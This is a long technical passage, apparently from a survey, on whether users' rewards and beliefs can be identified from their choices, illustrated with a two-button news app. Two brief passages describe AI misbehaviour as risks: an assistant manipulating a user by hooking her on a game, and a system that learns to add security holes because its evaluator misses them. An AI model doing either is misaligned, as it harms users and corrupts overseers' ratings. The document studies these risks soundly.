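In the two-button app, let $x$ be the reward for being on the news page, and keep the zeros that both models share. The reward for pressing "news" must then be $1-0.9x$. Any value of $x$ fits the records, and after the update the probability of pressing "news" is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-0.9x)}}.$$

As $x$ varies without limit, this forecast takes every value between 0 and 100 percent. To narrow this range, we need an assumption or a different kind of observation.

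Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in each state, the *anchor action*. Write $a_s$ for the anchor in state $s$. Rearranging the softmax equation gives

$$V(s)=r(s,a_s)-\sigma\log\pi(a_s \mid s)+\beta E[V(s') \mid s,a_s].$$

Each state has one such equation, and together they determine all the state values. The other rewards then follow from $r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a \mid s)+V(s)-\beta E[V(s')]$.

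The result is only as reliable as the anchors. The only action on each page of our app is to leave, so the anchors have to include the reward on each page. A common choice is to set that reward to zero, which gives the button model. If the page model is true, we will then forecast 73 percent after the update when the right answer is 31, and we won't be able to detect the error from the old records. Rawat and Rust stress this danger. They also describe a more natural anchor, from a study of people who read fiction in instalments, where the researchers set the reward for quitting the series to zero and assumed no further reward afterward.

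van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that an average can replace the anchor. It is enough to know, for each state, the average reward under some specified way of choosing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests taking such averages from a separate set of records that includes outcomes, such as how patients fared under standard care. An app could use average satisfaction ratings for each screen, but only if the ratings measured reward on the same scale as the choices.

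We can also restrict the form of the reward function. Suppose that rewards come only from pages, not from pressing buttons. Then $1-0.9x=0$, so $x$ is about 1.11, and the forecast after the update is 50 percent because both buttons now lead to the same page. This assumption is reasonable for many apps, but so is the assumption that pressing "news" is slightly unpleasant, and we cannot determine from the records which is right.

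Restrictions of this kind can be useful when they hold. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk by copying demonstrations and failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. A method that separated rewards from the effects of movement let the robot find a new way to crawl. The method's theoretical guarantee requires that each action's outcome be predictable with certainty and that rewards depend only on the state, but people's rewards often depend on what they do as well as where they end up.

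#### Watching the same user in two environments

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can do the work of an anchor. Suppose the same user has policy $\pi$ in one environment and $\tilde\pi$ in another, and mark everything that belongs to the second environment with a tilde. Subtracting one softmax equation from the other removes the unknown reward:

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s)}=\beta E[V(s')]-V(s)-\tilde\beta\tilde E[\tilde V(s')]+\tilde V(s).$$

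This gives one linear equation for each action in each state, with two unknown values per state. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward function up to a constant.

The update to our app is partly successful as an experiment. If the reader presses "news" 31 percent of the time afterwards, $x$ must be 2, provided that the other rewards are zero. If we drop that assumption, we can add 2 to the reward on each page and subtract 1.8 from the reward for each button, and the model will still fit the choices before and after the update. The two changes always cancel because each button leads to a page in both layouts. To tell these models apart, we would need something like a button that closes the app straight away.

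The environments also have to differ by enough to measure. If the "news" button went to the video page only one time in a hundred, the predictions of the button and page models would differ by about a third of a percentage point. Telling the models apart would then take tens of thousands of visits, compared with a few dozen after the full update. Cao and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the rewards when the equations are nearly redundant.

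The theorem assumes that the reward function is the same in both environments and that the user understands both. It does not apply to a reader who dislikes the redesign itself or has not noticed that the button changed.

The theorem also applies to two people who share a reward function but differ in how far ahead they look. In the page model, a reader with a discount factor of 0.5 would press "news" 55 percent of the time, since $-0.8+0.5\times 2=0.2$. The button model would still predict 73 percent for her. Comparing a patient reader with an impatient one could therefore show which model is right, if both readers wanted the same things. That assumption may be reasonable for expert drivers on the same route, but it is much less plausible for users of a news app, whose wants may differ in the ways the designer hopes to discover.

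#### Choosing the tasks

Amin and Singh go further and let the experimenter decide where every action leads. Their procedure first has the user choose between pairs of states, and each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same process finds the worst one. Next, the user chooses between staying in a given state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The probability of the best state at which she is indifferent between the two options gives the reward of the given state on a scale from 0 to 1. If she is indifferent at 70 percent, that reward is 0.7.

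One environment can test many states at once. Finding the best and worst of 1,000 states takes about ten rounds each, and seven more rounds determine every reward to within 0.01, so 27 environments are enough. The proof assumes that the user always chooses optimally and that rewards belong to states rather than actions, which rules out the button model from the start. It also assumes that the experimenter has far more control than any app designer has. A later section covers methods for choosing among the available environments.

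#### When no remedy is available

Sometimes a designer has no second environment and no assumption they can justify. For such cases, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, derive the tightest possible bounds on what would happen after a change. When the outcome is a single number, the possible answers form an interval. In our app, if we know only that $x$ lies between 0 and 2, the forecast after the update ranges from 31 to 73 percent.

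An assistant may have to act without knowing which reward function is the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing approaches into three groups. Some methods pick any reward function that fits the behaviour and treat it as correct. Others choose the plan with the best worst-case result across the reward functions that fit. The rest minimise the average loss, weighting the possible reward functions by a prior.

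Lazzati and Metelli show that a seemingly neutral prior, which gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, makes some policies more probable than others before there is any data. They propose priors that give all policies equal weight, and derive a formula for the average of the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. These priors remove this bias but, like Beck and Chang's, add no information about the particular user.

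### Predictions that need no single answer

Some questions have the same answer under every reward function that fits. One is how much better one policy is than another in the present environment. The loan explains why. Over a whole sequence of states, the changes to the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\big[\beta h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)\big]=-h(s_0),$$

because each advance cancels the next repayment. Only the starting state matters, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. van der Laan and colleagues use this to prove that the log-probability reward gives correct differences in value between any two policies. In our app, always pressing "news" beats always pressing "video" by 1 in the button model and in the page model, and the log-probabilities of −0.31 and −1.31 also differ by 1. An assistant that chooses on a user's behalf could rank its options this way, as long as the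 actions still lead where they did and she discounts the future as before.

Some predictions of behaviour under new conditions are the same for every model in the equivalent set, and others differ between models. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out which predictions are the same. The table illustrates several of its results with the two-button app, showing how often the reader presses "news" after each change.

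| Change | Button model | Page model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Pressing "news" costs an extra 0.5 | 62% | 62% |
| The reward or cost of pressing "news" halves | 62% | 80% |
| The reader's discount factor falls to 0.5 | 73% | 55% |
| "News" opens the video page | 73% | 31% |

Adding a known amount to a reward doesn't change any of the loans, so all the models that fit the behaviour agree about the result. But the designer has to know the amount on the user's own reward scale, and knowing that a fee is one euro isn't enough to work out how much it lowers the user's reward.

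Removing an option, for example by hiding an icon, is also safe, because its advance and repayment disappear together. If the home screen had a third button worth as much as "video", both models would predict that the user chooses "news" 58 percent of the time, rising to 73 percent once the third button was removed. But Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that when the removal also makes some states unreachable, the prediction holds only under further conditions. Van der Laan and colleagues add that predictions for a restricted set of options remain valid if the user's choices also become more or less noisy by a known amount.

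In the page model, the reader in effect loses 1.8 in reward when she presses the button and gains 2 on the news page. The other changes in the table affect the loss and the gain differently. If the button leads elsewhere, she never gets the 2. A lower discount factor makes the 2 worth less to her when she decides whether to press. Halving the reward for pressing halves the loss but leaves the gain unchanged, so the button model predicts fewer presses and the page model predicts more.

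Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show that there is generally no unique prediction of how one group of people would behave with another group's preferences. For example, a designer might ask how new users would behave if they had the tastes of long-standing users. Assumptions about the form of the reward function can make more predictions unique, but those predictions are only as reliable as the assumptions. Predicting how well off people will be is harder still, because it requires knowing how they will behave, and even that is not always enough.

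Much of what an assistant does, such as reordering a feed, changes where the user's actions lead, so the guarantee does not extend to it.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on American farmland. An earlier study had modelled owners' decisions about whether to plant crops. Its author had no good information about some of the costs of switching between land uses and set them to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added resale prices, which they treated as a measure of the land's value to its owners, and the prices were inconsistent with costs of zero. The original and corrected models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. They gave different predictions, some in opposite directions, for a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

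## Proofs about what users want, when their way of choosing is unknown

The button and page models differ in what the reader enjoys, but in both she pursues it by the softmax rule. Without some assumption about how she chooses, her behaviour puts no limit on what she might want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when many theories fit, does not help.

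### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer knows the user's whole policy $\pi$. They model her way of choosing as a planner, a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A planner $p$ and a reward function $r$ together explain her behaviour if $p(r)=\pi$. They prove that for every policy $\pi$ and reward function $r$, some planner satisfies this equation. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function satisfies it.

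Such a planner describes someone whose wants have no effect on what she does. A reader who opens her news app purely out of habit comes close to this extreme case.

New environments don't solve the problem either. Redirecting the "news" button could tell the button and page models apart because we assumed that the reader would keep using the same known planner. But a policy can specify what she would do under every possible layout of the app, and the one-line proof works for that larger policy too. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of ambiguity to the two that Amin and Singh described. It arises when people may choose badly, and observing them in more tasks may not remove it.

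Some explanations that fit the behaviour are very simple. Suppose a reader always presses "news" and never "video". The table shows three explanations for this.

| Planner | Reward for "news" | Reward for "video" | Why she presses "news" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same thing whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | She would press it anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 is more than 0 |
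| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 is less than 0 |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these explanations *degenerate*. We can build all three for any policy. The first gives everything a reward of 0, the second gives a reward of 1 to whatever the user does, and the third gives a reward of −1 to whatever the user does. Under the first, nothing an assistant did would matter to her. Under the second, it should open the news for her, and under the third, it should open the videos.

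If the assistant has no idea which explanation is right, it cannot avoid the risk of a large mistake. The *regret* of a policy is how far its total reward falls short of the best possible total. Suppose the reader's rewards may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If the assistant always opens the news, its regret is 2 when she values news at −1 and videos at 1. Tossing a coin cuts the worst regret to 1, the lowest any rule can achieve. In general, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible, a result Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. The worst regret can be more than half of that maximum. With ten buttons, even the best rule risks a regret of 1.8 out of 2.

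This is a worst-case statement and doesn't establish how likely the worst case is. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2018) thought this part added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues, and that the main new contribution was the argument about simplicity.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Suppose the shortest program for a reader's policy is a million bits long. We can recover the policy from any planner and reward function that explain it by applying the planner to the reward function. If the instruction to do this takes 100 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instruction to a shorter one would give a program for the policy of less than a million bits.

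We can also turn the policy into a degenerate explanation with a short instruction, such as "reward whatever the policy does with 1 and everything else with 0". If this takes 200 bits, the degenerate explanation needs at most 1,000,200 bits. It is therefore within 300 bits of the simplest possible explanation.

A similar argument applies to a user's true planner and reward function. If we reverse the sign of every reward and change the planner to reverse the signs back before using them, the behaviour stays the same and the program grows by only a few bits. But the new reward function is the exact opposite of what the user wants.

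Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for any programming language in which these operations are short. The proofs don't show that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. The size of the difference matters because, under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation. If reversing the signs adds ten bits, the prior still favours the true reward function over its opposite by about 1,000 to 1. The degenerate explanations would be a far bigger problem if the true one were thousands of bits longer than they are.

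Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable explanation, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about which actions are mistakes, is longer. They argue that such an explanation must contain the size of each bias. For example, in an experiment on *anchoring*, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that the policy doesn't contain all the information needed to pick out the mistakes. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answer is rational in some well-known choices between gambles. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates wants from mistakes.

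The second argument is the most relevant, because the degenerate explanations also contain everything in the policy, including the effects of every bias. Disagreement between people suggests that choosing one reasonable explanation takes extra information, but doesn't show how much. One NeurIPS reviewer called this a strong assumption that the submitted draft did not justify, and asked for limits on the constants involved. The reviewer found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

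The choice of programming language matters too. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward function, and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Switching between two given languages changes an explanation's complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, and how to define that is an open problem.

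Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate explanations among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of just the planner or just the reward function fails because each degenerate explanation has one extremely simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but it would still allow a mixture in which the user is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

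### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about a person's rewards or planner that we cannot get from observing her. For example, if a reader swears after pressing a button, we might assume that she pressed it by mistake, but her behaviour alone does not establish this. They compare this to Hume's argument that what is the case never implies what ought to be the case without a further premise.

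Their example is a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of cards would let her opponent Bob win, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and expect him to because he seems confident. The reward functions in these two explanations are exact opposites.

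If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code and see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But we would have to be sure that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and it is much harder to establish what activity in a human brain represents. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but they argue that it would work only because we already make many normative assumptions about other people.

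People agree about many of one another's mistakes. A commenter under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that someone who tried heroin would probably go on to behave as if they wanted it. An AI system could therefore infer that people want heroin and that not taking it is a mistake. This explanation can fit all of their behaviour, yet almost everyone would reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such agreement supports their conclusion, because people could not have learned these judgements from behaviour alone and so must share some assumptions. Designers can also look for assumptions in this agreement. But an assistant cannot infer from the agreement that heroin is bad for people how many of a reader's thirty daily visits to a news app are mistakes.

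#### Modelling known biases

Another response is to build known biases into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for several biases, including *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly. They inferred people's preferences and biases together.

Suppose a reader values an evening of videos at 6 and feeling rested the next day at 10, and divides each reward by one plus the delay in days. On the evening itself, the videos are worth 6 and feeling rested is worth $10/2=5$, so she watches. Ten days ahead, the videos are worth $6/11=0.55$ and feeling rested is worth $10/12=0.83$, so she would choose to go to bed. Her preference switches twelve hours before the evening. A reader with an ordinary discount factor would never switch, because waiting shrinks both values in the same proportion. If the app let her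 block videos in advance, we could test whether she changes her mind at the predicted time.

The test could rule out an ordinary discounter with fixed wants, but not one whose desire for videos really grows as the evening approaches. A block that she cannot remove would benefit a reader whose wants are fixed and whose planner causes the change, but it would deprive a reader whose desire grows of something she wants. To prefer the model with fixed wants, we have to assume that the change comes from her planner and not her wants. This assumption is often sensible, but it is normative.

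The choice also affects whether an assistant has a reason to manipulate its user. Suppose a reader gets a reward of 1 from a session, and the assistant could instead hook her on a game worth only 0.5 to her, given what she wants now. The assistant assigns a 1 percent chance to the theory that whatever she does is what she wants, in which case the game would be worth 100. Its expected reward from hooking her is $0.01\times100+0.99\times0.5=1.495$, which is more than 1, so it would hook her. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this danger is general. It is worse when the user chooses imperfectly, because the assistant can then gain by taking control even if it is certain of what she wants.

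#### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

We could learn how people make mistakes by giving them tasks with known goals, instead of listing their biases in advance. Two short tasks can rule out two of the degenerate explanations of a reader's behaviour. Suppose we ask her to find a news story and later to find a video. If she usually presses the right button each time, she is not indifferent, because an indifferent planner would do the same thing for both goals. She is not anti-greedy either, because an anti-greedy planner would press the wrong button.

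This approach works only if the user adopts the goals we give her and chooses in the same way when pursuing her own. A planner that is sensible in experiments but indifferent at home would pass both tests. Shah and colleagues tried the approach on simulated users and, according to Skalse and Abate, found significant practical difficulties.

#### Why the model of mistakes is the hard part

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in a 2015 blog post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He argued that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, nobody knew how to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Better predictions don't solve this, because a perfect model of the person's behaviour would reproduce their mistakes. To make better decisions than the person does,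 a system has to identify which of their actions are mistakes, so its decisions can only be as good as its model of those mistakes.

In a 2017 post on misspecification, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned that a model can be wrong about what people want when they follow long-term plans. A student may study every night for an exam without enjoying it, and a model that looks only a day ahead could infer that she likes studying.

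These arguments and the theorem don't show that all models of a person's mistakes are equally good. Known goals, choices made in advance and widely shared judgements can be evidence against a model, if we state the assumptions that make them relevant.

### How wrong the assumed planner can be

Any planner we assume will be at least slightly wrong, so we need to know which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate consider an analyst who assumes one planner while the user follows another. The analyst finds a reward function that explains the user's policy under the assumed planner, and Skalse and Abate compare it with the user's true reward function by two standards. The weaker standard requires the two functions to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

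Suppose the analyst assumes that the user chooses noisily but values each action as if all her later choices will be perfect. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred reward function meets the weaker standard, whatever the user's true reward function is, exactly when she takes every action some of the time and the best action more often than any other. Her choices among the other actions can otherwise follow any pattern.

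For example, a reader might pick the best of three articles 50 percent of the time, the second best 20 percent and the worst 30 percent, perhaps because the worst has a catchy headline. The analyst will identify the best article but rank the other two in the wrong order. An assistant could use this ranking to choose an article for her, but it would choose the worst one if the best were unavailable. If the catchy headline drew more than half of her clicks, the analyst would also misidentify the best article.

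The stricter standard allows errors only in the noise level. If the analyst assumes that $\sigma=1$ when it is really 2, every inferred difference in value is half its true size, but the order is still correct. The same is true of the softmax rule used for the button and page models. Skalse and Abate find no form of misspecification that the standard allows when the analyst assumes that the user always chooses optimally.

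#### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

Errors about how far ahead the user looks, or about where her actions lead, are more dangerous. Suppose a reader's true discount factor is 0.9 but the analyst assumes 0.89. She presses "news" 73 percent of the time, so the analyst concludes that the reward for pressing it plus 0.89 times the reward for being on the news page must equal 1. Rewards of 179 for pressing and −200 for the page fit her behaviour exactly. But an assistant that used these rewards with the correct discount factor would value "news" at $179-0.9\times200=-1$ and open the videos instead.

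Something similar happens if the analyst thinks that refreshing a feed brings up a good post 50 percent of the time when the true figure is 51 percent. If refreshing seems to be worth 1 to the reader, rewards of −99 for a good post and 101 for a dull one fit that value. With the true frequencies, the same rewards make refreshing worth −1. The assumed planner fails in the same way if the analyst knows the true frequencies but the reader believes the wrong ones.

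Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can leave the inferred reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale where 0 is no difference and 1 is the largest. The result for the discount factor holds except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. They find this worrying because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out from someone's behaviour.

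But the rewards in these examples are unrealistic. If we know that being on the news page is worth between 0 and 2, assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the estimated value of "news" by at most 0.02. The theorems consider every possible reward function, so they show that a small error can do harm, but not that it usually does. Reasonable limits on the rewards can keep the harm small, but we have to get those limits from a source other than the choices.

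Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. If a reader presses "news" 50.5 percent of the time and we measure 49.5 percent, we will infer the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate show that this kind of error can happen with any planner whose policies change smoothly with the rewards. They add that the proof depends on reward functions very close to zero, which real users are unlikely to have.

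### Weaker assumptions than rationality

Some recent work replaces optimal or noisily optimal choice with a weaker assumption.

#### Evaluators with known beliefs

A person who rates the work of an AI system may give a high rating because she has misunderstood what the system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that we know what she believes about each piece of work. They describe the work by a list of features, such as whether a program runs and whether it has a security hole. If $r_i$ is how much she values feature $i$, then

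$$\text{rating}=\sum_i e_i\,r_i, \qquad \text{true value}=\sum_i f_i\,r_i,$$

where $e_i$ is how strongly she believes the feature is present and $f_i$ is how strongly it really is.

Suppose a user values working code at 2 and a security hole at −5. She misses the hole in a working program and rates the program 2, although its true value to her is −3. If she misses every hole, her ratings will fit any value for holes, even a positive one, and a system trained to match a positive value might add holes on purpose. If she notices the hole in a second working program, she will rate that program −3. We can then work out that a hole is worth −5 to her and correct her first rating.

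In general, the remaining ambiguity consists of all changes to her values that would leave every rating the same but alter the true value of some piece of work. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if we can write the true features of every possible piece of work as a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw. Her beliefs can be wrong as long as they are varied enough and we know what they are.

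This last condition is demanding. If we had only the first program and thought that she had noticed its hole, we would conclude that holes don't bother her. Lang and Forré also point out that a belief model with a single feature called "goodness" can explain any set of ratings, but that we couldn't know this model without already knowing what she values. They relax the requirement by showing that a broader belief model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model.

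#### Users who are still learning

Someone who has just joined a film service may not yet know which films she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from her choices while she finds out. The observer sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

A weaker assumption is that the user has *no regret*, meaning that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do almost as well as she does by always predicting that her latest choice is the best one. But the observer cannot learn how much she likes anything else. A user who watches thrillers from the first day would have no regret if she loved thrillers and disliked everything else, or if she liked all films equally.

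A stronger assumption is that she chooses by the softmax rule, using estimates of her own rewards that become accurate over time. The observer can then count her choices and take logarithms, as if she had known her tastes from the start. Suppose a new user presses "news" half the time for her first 100 visits, and 73 percent of the time after she learns that it is worth 1 more to her than "video". This method estimates the difference as 0.89 after 1,000 visits and 0.99 after 10,000.

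Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the total error of this method. The limit is looser when some options are rarely chosen, because a small error in a low probability greatly changes its logarithm. They assume the observer knows the noise level and the user's estimates approach the truth. If she settled on a false belief about what she enjoys, the method would converge on that belief. They also acknowledge that softmax choice does not capture the limits of human reasoning, since a perfect softmax chooser would have to know the exact value of every option.

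#### Several people who all choose badly

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use records from several people who share a goal but are not equally good at reaching it. They assume a known upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every person stays within their limit, so adding a person can narrow the set but never widen it.

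Kim and colleagues prove that the set of possible reward functions can shrink to the right ones even if nobody comes close to the best behaviour, provided that the group's records cover enough of the task. In one test, simulated travellers crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each traveller knew only one of them. The routes that were best under the inferred rewards fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one traveller and by 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that assumes noisy rationality, the shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often.

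They found a similar advantage when they trained a small language model on examples from five sources, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools correctly. The trained model had to score fully correct answers above answers with at most one mistake. It did so 75 percent of the time with all five sources. The standard method averaged 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

The results depend on the limits, which Kim and colleagues admit may be unknown in practice. Suppose that the rewards for news and videos are positive and add up to 1, and that a reader always chooses videos. If we assume she falls short by at most 0.1, news is worth at most 0.55. If a second reader with the same wants and the same limit always chooses news, news must be worth at least 0.45. But if we allow each reader a shortfall of 1, every reward function fits again. Kim and colleagues suggest starting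 with loose limits and tightening them while checking the model's performance on other data. Limits that are too tight may rule out the true reward function.

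## Proofs about what users believe

Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may expect a dry day, or she may not mind getting wet. Even if we know her planner, we cannot tell from her choice which is true, because a difference in beliefs can offset a difference in wants.

Suppose that carrying the umbrella costs her 1 unit of reward, getting wet costs her $w$, and she puts the chance of rain at $p$. Without the umbrella she loses $pw$ on average, so she is better off leaving it at home if

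$$p\,w<1.$$

If she thinks rain is unlikely ($p=0.1$) and hates getting wet ($w=4$), her expected loss from leaving the umbrella behind is 0.4. The loss is also 0.4 if she is fairly sure it will rain ($p=0.8$) and hardly minds getting wet ($w=0.5$). A softmax user with $\sigma=1$ would leave it behind 65 percent of the time in either case. From years of such choices we could learn that $pw$ is 0.4, but not what $p$ and $w$ are.

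Now suppose a weather app tells her that rain is certain, and she believes it. If $w=4$, she will leave the umbrella at home only 5 percent of the time, but if $w=0.5$, she will still do so 62 percent of the time. Rain warnings would help her in the first case and annoy her in the second.

Beliefs also add far more unknowns than wants do. The app with 50 screens and four buttons on each had 200 unknown rewards. If we don't know where the user thinks each button leads, there are another 9,800 unknowns, because each of the 200 buttons has 49 independent probabilities.

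### Assuming that her beliefs are accurate

Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. We can then estimate those beliefs from records of what happened and infer what people want from their choices. The proofs about the button and page models relied on this assumption.

Rawat and Rust call it a "strong identifying assumption". If it rains on 30 percent of days, we would conclude that $w$ is $0.4/0.3$, or about 1.33. Suppose $w$ is actually 4 and the woman believes the chance of rain is 10 percent. Our model would fit her past choices perfectly, but it would predict that she leaves the umbrella at home on 42 percent of the days when she knows it will rain, rather than the correct 5 percent.

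Rational expectations are plausible for things a user has tried many times, such as pressing a familiar button, but less so for rare events. If an anxious news reader thinks a disaster is ten times as likely as it is, and we assume her expectations are rational, we would wrongly infer that disasters matter to her ten times as much as they do. An assistant might then send her more alerts, when learning how small the risk is would help her more.

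### Assuming that we know what she wants

The opposite approach is to assume we know what people want and infer what they believe. Games suit this approach because we can reasonably assume that the players want to win. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to some of the world's best tennis players. In a service game, one player serves every point until someone has won at least four points and leads by two. Each serve can go to the opponent's left, to the right or straight at the body.

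Anderson and colleagues give the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The unknowns are the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in and, if it does, how likely it is to win the point. A player who varies the direction must think the options are about equally good, unless the choices are very noisy. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.001 and a player serves left 70 percent of the time and right 30 percent, the believed chances of winning differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

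Even here, the choices don't determine all the beliefs. A player who thinks every direction has a 60 percent chance of success would mix them the same way as one who thinks every direction has an 80 percent chance. In each situation the choices give two independent numbers, while the beliefs about three directions have six. Anderson and colleagues therefore describe the beliefs at all scores with just 32 parameters. They also fit the model to both the directions and the results of the serves, so the estimated beliefs are a compromise between the actual odds and the beliefs that would best explain the choices.

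The estimates depend heavily on how far ahead we assume the player looks. Rafael Nadal won 79 percent of his service games against Roger Federer in the data. His inferred beliefs imply that he would win 64 percent if we assume he planned for the whole game, and 81 percent if we assume he thought only about the current point. Anderson and colleagues compared these versions, and a third in which players think only about the current serve, for ten pairings of server and receiver. The whole-game version fitted best for one pairing, the point version for four and the serve version for three. A purely descriptive model did better for the other two.

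They conclude that the players choose well given their beliefs but are wrong about their own and their opponents' strengths. They estimate that Nadal could have won 92 percent of his service games against Novak Djokovic, instead of 71 percent, by choosing better serve directions, if Djokovic had kept returning serve the same way. They don't recommend this strategy, because opponents would eventually notice the pattern and adapt.

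The players might know the true odds but use a favourite serve less often to keep the opponent guessing in later games. We would mistake this strategy for a false belief, because we assumed that each player cares only about the current game.

Researchers also disagree about whether the players make mistakes at all. If players mix their serves optimally, each direction should be equally successful. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's results were very close to this prediction. Anderson and colleagues argue that their test is more sensitive because it follows whole games, in which small advantages add up. Raising the chance of winning each point from 50 to 55 percent raises the chance of winning the game from 50 to 62 percent.

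### The same trade-off in perception

Psychologists face this problem when they study how people judge what they see and hear. A *Bayesian observer model* has three parts. The prior $q(s)$ describes what the person expects before looking or listening. The *likelihood* $q(x \mid s)$ describes how probable she thinks a sensation $x$ is when the true state of the world is $s$. The *loss function* $L(s,\hat s)$ gives the cost of answering $\hat s$ when the truth is $s$. Her best answer minimises the expected loss:

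$$\hat s(x)=\arg\min_{\hat s}\int q(x \mid s)\,q(s)\,L(s,\hat s)\,ds.$$

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar point out in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* that the best answer depends only on the product of the prior, the likelihood and the loss. We can multiply each of them by its own function of $s$, and the best answer stays the same if the three functions multiply to a constant.

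For example, a user hears a faint sound and has to decide whether to check her phone for a message. The table shows three models of her.

| | Chance of a message before she hears anything | Cost of missing a message, if a needless check costs 1 | How she weighs the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectant | 50% | 1 | Correctly |
| Worried | 20% | 4 | Correctly |
| Credulous | 20% | 1 | As if it were four times stronger evidence of a message |

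All three models predict that she checks whenever a message would be more likely than background noise to produce the sound. In the worried model, for instance, her low expectation of a message gives checking a weight of $0.2\times4=0.8$, the same as the weight of $0.8\times1$ for not checking. Her choice therefore depends only on the sound, as it does in the expectant model.

Acerbi and colleagues list three ways to remove the ambiguity. Researchers can restrict the likelihood with a theory of how the senses produce noise, assume that people adopt the costs set by the experiment's payment scheme, or take measurements in other conditions. The assumption about costs holds only if people value the payments as the experimenter intends.

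### What several noise levels add

*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* (Hahn, Wang and Wei, 2026) shows that researchers can often recover all three parts under certain restrictions. An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition*.

The proofs concern someone who judges a single continuous quantity, such as the tilt $\theta$ of a line. Her senses turn the tilt into a signal $F(\theta)$ and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Her precision at each tilt is $J(\theta)=F'(\theta)^2/\sigma^2$. The penalty for an error is its size raised to a power $p$, where $p=2$ gives squared error and a higher $p$ penalizes large errors more. The proofs also assume that the noise is small, that $F$ and the prior are smooth, and that there are enough trials to know the distribution of her answers.

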